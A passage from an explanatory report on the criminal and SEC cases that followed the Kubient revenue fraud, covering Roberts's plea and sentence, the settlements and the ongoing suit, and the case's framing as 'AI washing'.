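Coen resigned from the board on 1 December 2023. Weiss remained finance chief until 1 June 2024. On 25 July 2024 Kubient filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells the company's assets and pays its creditors before its shareholders. Under the terms of its 2023 loan to Adomni, Kubient could not demand repayment of the $2 million for almost two more years.

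## The criminal and civil cases, 2024 to 2026

On 16 September 2024, less than two months after Kubient filed for bankruptcy, federal authorities brought three cases. Prosecutors charged Paul Roberts with one count of securities fraud, and he pleaded guilty the same day before Judge Jennifer Rochon in the Southern District of New York. After the plea, the SEC sued him in the same court. It sued Joshua Weiss, the former finance chief, and Grainne Coen, the former audit committee chair, in a separate civil case.

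### One criminal count and nine civil claims

In *United States of America v. Paul Roberts* (2024), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Roberts with violating Rule 10b-5, which bans fraud in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. At a trial, prosecutors would have had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he "willfully and knowingly" deceived investors about something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would consider important. They would not have had to show that a particular investor relied on his lies or that he sold any shares himself.

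By pleading guilty, Roberts admitted the elements of the crime, though not necessarily every email and date in the charging document. The core of the government's account, that he knowingly defrauded Kubient's investors, is therefore no longer an allegation.

The SEC cannot send anyone to prison, and it has less to prove. In a civil case it must show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, and recklessness is generally enough for fraud. The SEC (2024) made nine claims against Roberts:

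| Claim | Provision | Accusation | State of mind alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Securities Act, Section 17(a) | Fraud in offering or selling shares | Intent, knowledge or severe recklessness |
| 2 | Exchange Act, Section 10(b), and Rule 10b-5 | Fraud in connection with the purchase or sale of shares | Knowledge or recklessness |
| 3 | Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5(b) | Helping Kubient make false statements | Knowing assistance |
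| 4 | Rule 13b2-2 | Misleading the audit firm | None specified |
| 5 | Section 13(b)(5) and Rule 13b2-1 | Falsifying records and evading accounting controls | Knowledge |
| 6 | Rule 13a-14 | Signing false certifications | None specified |
| 7 | Section 13(a) and related rules | Helping Kubient file false reports | Knowing assistance |
| 8 | Section 13(b)(2)(A) | Helping Kubient keep inaccurate books | Knowing assistance |
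| 9 | Section 13(b)(2)(B)(ii) | Helping Kubient operate without adequate accounting controls | Knowing assistance |

The SEC accused Roberts both of committing fraud and of helping Kubient commit it because his job title changed. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a false statement under Rule 10b-5(b) is whoever has ultimate authority over it. Roberts was not chief executive when Kubient went public, so the SEC treated the company as the maker of the statements in the IPO documents and Roberts as its helper. He was interim chief executive by the time of the third-quarter report in November 2020, and the SEC accused him of making the false statements himself from that report onward.

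The guilty plea left Roberts little room to contest the civil case, because courts generally don't let a defendant deny in a civil suit what he had to admit to be convicted of a crime. He could still dispute the remedies the SEC sought, which were a permanent injunction, civil penalties, a ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company, and disgorgement (giving up the profits of the wrongdoing, with interest).

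### A year and a day

Roberts's sentencing, originally scheduled for 18 December 2024, took place on 20 March 2025. Judge Rochon sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, followed by one year of supervised release, during which he must obey conditions set by the court.

The maximum sentence for the offence was 20 years, about twenty times what he received. Few defendants get anywhere near the maximum, so the gap is weak evidence of leniency. The U.S. Attorney's Office said it gave the figure "for informational purposes only".

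The federal sentencing guidelines would be a better measure. Judges must consult them but need not follow them, and in fraud cases the recommended range depends heavily on the estimated loss. When the U.S. Attorney's Office announced the sentence, it gave no guideline range or loss estimate and did not mention forfeiture or restitution. It also did not describe either side's arguments, so Judge Rochon's reasons are unclear.

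The loss would have been hard to estimate. Investors put about $33 million into the two share sales and ended up with shares in a bankrupt company, but Kubient was small and unprofitable and might have failed anyway. The false revenue came to only $1.3 million, but that figure doesn't measure what investors lost. Even a $1.3 million loss would usually lead to a recommended sentence of about two years or more for a first offender who pleaded guilty, so Judge Rochon probably went below the recommended range.

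The extra day made Roberts eligible for early release. Under Section 3624(b) of Title 18 of the US Code, federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off for good conduct for each year of their sentence, but only if the sentence is longer than one year. With full credit, someone sentenced to a year and a day would serve about 312 days, compared with 365 for someone sentenced to exactly one year. Judges know this, and a year and a day is a common sentence in federal court.

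### What Roberts gained

Kubient awarded Roberts a $250,000 bonus for each of its two share sales and $90,000 for his performance in 2020. The SEC counts all three bonuses, totaling $590,000, as benefits of the fraud. Prosecutors listed only the two offering bonuses, which have the clearest link to the crime. Roberts would have a somewhat better argument for keeping the $90,000, since his contract provided for an annual bonus. But that bonus rewarded his performance in a year when he was fabricating much of the company's revenue.

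Roberts never sold his shares. When the share price peaked in February 2021, his stake had shrunk to about 19 percent of the company but was worth over $32 million. At the last Nasdaq price, his roughly two million shares were worth around $200,000.

Roberts's unsold shares gave him a strong motive for the fraud but brought him no cash. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court limited disgorgement to a wrongdoer's net profits, so his bonuses are the obvious target. A court can also impose a civil penalty as large as the defendant's gain.

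Roberts settled part of the SEC's case on the day it was filed. According to the SEC (2024), he consented to injunctions against future violations of the provisions he was charged under, subject to court approval, and agreed to litigate the remedies. If he violated the injunctions, he could face punishment for contempt of court as well as a new case.

Bloomberg Law's *Kubient's Stock Offerings Touted False Revenue From AI, SEC Says* (2024) also reported the partial settlement. Only that settlement can be confirmed. It is unclear whether the court has since entered a final judgment or barred Roberts from running another public company, or how much he must pay.

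### The judgment against Weiss

Weiss's case took almost two years to settle. The court entered a final judgment on 8 July 2026, to which he consented without admitting the allegations. It is much narrower than the case the SEC first brought:

| | What the SEC charged or sought in 2024 | What the July 2026 judgment contains |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud on investors | Section 17(a), Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Injunction under Section 17(a)(3) only |
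| Records and the auditor | Rules 13b2-1 and 13b2-2 | Injunctions under both rules |
| Certifications | Rule 13a-14 | No injunction under this rule |
| Kubient's reports, books and controls | Aiding and abetting the company's violations | Injunction against controlling anyone who commits such violations |
| Money | Civil penalty, disgorgement with interest, and repayment to Kubient | $30,000 civil penalty |
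| Future roles | Officer and director bar | Three-year officer and director bar |

The biggest change is in the fraud claims. Under Section 10(b), the SEC would have had to prove that Weiss acted knowingly or recklessly. Section 17(a)(3) prohibits business practices that operate as a fraud on buyers of securities, and the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that negligence is enough to violate it. The judgment therefore contains no injunction that depends on Weiss having meant to deceive investors.

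The consent judgment against Weiss was a settlement, and the court did not find after a trial that he was merely careless. The SEC may have wanted to avoid the cost of a trial, or it may have doubted that it could prove intent, since Roberts had repeatedly lied to Weiss before the internal warning of December 2020.

The judgment's financial terms were mild. In its complaint against Weiss and Coen (2024), the SEC had asked the court to make Weiss repay Kubient under Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which can require finance chiefs to return bonuses when misconduct leads to a restatement of the company's accounts. When the SEC announced the judgment, it mentioned neither disgorgement nor a Section 304 repayment. The $30,000 penalty is less than a quarter of the combined value of the bonus and shares that Kubient's board awarded Weiss in January 2021.

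The career restrictions may affect Weiss more. On 10 July 2026, the SEC suspended him from practicing before it as an accountant, in a separate order that he also consented to without admitting its findings. The suspension effectively shuts him out of accounting work on public companies' SEC filings. He can apply for reinstatement after one year, when the officer and director bar will still have about two years to run.

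### The case against Coen

Weiss's settlement left Coen as the only defendant still fighting the SEC's lawsuit. The SEC described the litigation as "ongoing" on 23 July 2026, the latest confirmed status. Weiss's consent does not bind Coen, and it contains no admission that the SEC could use against her.

The SEC charged her with fraud under Sections 17(a) and 10(b), misleading the auditor, and aiding Kubient's false reporting. Unlike Weiss, she does not face claims over false certifications or accounting records. The SEC is seeking an injunction, a civil penalty and an officer and director bar against her, but not disgorgement.

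The case against her is notable because she was an outside director. Fenwick called it "unusual, although not unprecedented" for the SEC to sue a director who has no operating role at a company accused of fraud. The firm gave six examples from 2010 to 2022, two of them involving audit committee chairs. *Kubient Case Shows SEC's Willingness To Charge Directors* (Lee, Riely and Zheng, 2024) also treated the charges as a sign of the agency's attitude toward boards.

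An SEC official quoted by Jenner & Block said the case should send "an important signal to gatekeepers", the people whose checks are supposed to keep a company honest. The law firm called the charges against Weiss and Coen significant. Winston & Strawn connected the case to a warning from Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, that the agency would act against gatekeepers who betrayed their positions of trust and broke securities laws. He meant lawyers, auditors and underwriters as well as directors.

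How far the case extends directors' liability depends on which allegations succeed. The SEC alleges, in part, that Coen failed to investigate the warning properly or to correct the offering documents. If it won on that basis, directors would have reason to worry, because they work part-time and depend on executives for information. Coen took the warning to a lawyer the same day, and a director could reasonably ask how much more she had to do, and how quickly.

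The other part concerns her alleged statement to the auditor in March 2021 that she knew of no complaints about financial reporting. A ruling against her here would add little to existing law, because a director doesn't need an operating role or much time to answer an auditor truthfully. This is the stronger part of the SEC's case, and it makes the suit less threatening to conscientious directors than some commentators suggest.

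Kubient had also designated Coen as its "audit committee financial expert". Public companies must either have such an expert or explain why they don't. Under SEC rules, the designation does not increase a director's legal duties or liability. It could still hurt Coen at trial by making it harder for her to argue that she didn't understand why unscanned data mattered to the accounts.

The SEC's priorities have changed since it brought the case. In *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, Covington lawyer Hodgkins writes that the agency now puts fraud ahead of technical violations and that its enforcement activity has fallen drastically, and criticizes this as a break with decades of practice. The suit against Coen fits the new priorities reasonably well because it accuses her of fraud and of lying to an auditor. But the 2024 commentary is a poor guide to how many outside directors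 the SEC will sue now.

### "AI washing" or ordinary revenue fraud

"AI washing", a term modeled on "greenwashing", means overstating what a company's AI does. The government encouraged people to see the Kubient case as AI washing. When Roberts pleaded guilty, Daniel Brubaker of the U.S. Postal Inspection Service, which investigated the case, said Roberts had been "caught lying about Kubient's AI fraud detection tool". The press often presented the case the same way, as in Varona (2025), *Ex-Kubient CEO Gets 1 Year For Lying About AI Fraud Tool*.

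Prosecutors charged Roberts with misleading investors about both revenue and how well KAI worked. He had no test to support the 300 percent claim. Using that claim to sell shares would have been a serious lie even if Kubient had never booked any revenue from the KAI contracts.

Most of the case would look the same if Kubient had sold ordinary software. Six of the SEC's nine claims against Roberts concern accounts, auditors, certifications or controls. To show that the false statements in the IPO documents were material, the SEC pointed to the size of the false revenue rather than to the 300 percent claim. In announcing the charges, it described KAI simply as "a software program". Prosecutors talked more about AI, but they also gave priority to the financial fraud. On the day of the sentencing, Acting U.S. Attorney Matthew Podolsky began by saying that Roberts had "cooked the books".

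The SEC's case against Delphia, an investment adviser, is a purer example of AI washing because the AI claim itself was the violation. Delphia told clients that it used AI and machine learning to analyze their data and make investment decisions, but the SEC found that it did not have the capabilities it claimed. The firm settled in March 2024 without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $225,000 penalty. KAI, by contrast, was a real tool, and nobody charged Roberts with pretending that it used AI.

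The Kubient case is best understood as a revenue fraud that also involved false claims about an AI product. The revenue made it seem that large customers valued KAI, and the supposed beta test explained where the revenue had come from. An investor who believed both could see the $1.3 million as the start of a growing AI business. Without the test, it would have looked more like an unexplained jump in sales at a company that had almost none.

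The AI label does not seem to have made Roberts's sentence especially harsh. Eslinger (2025) reported in *AI Startup CEO Gets 1-Year Sentence For $40M Fraud* that a California federal judge gave one year in prison to the founder of another company, which purported to sell AI software for automating business tasks. The $40 million in that headline is more than Kubient raised in its two share sales combined. Two sentences from different judges are too few to establish a pattern, but neither suggests that courts punish investor fraud more severely when the product is AI.
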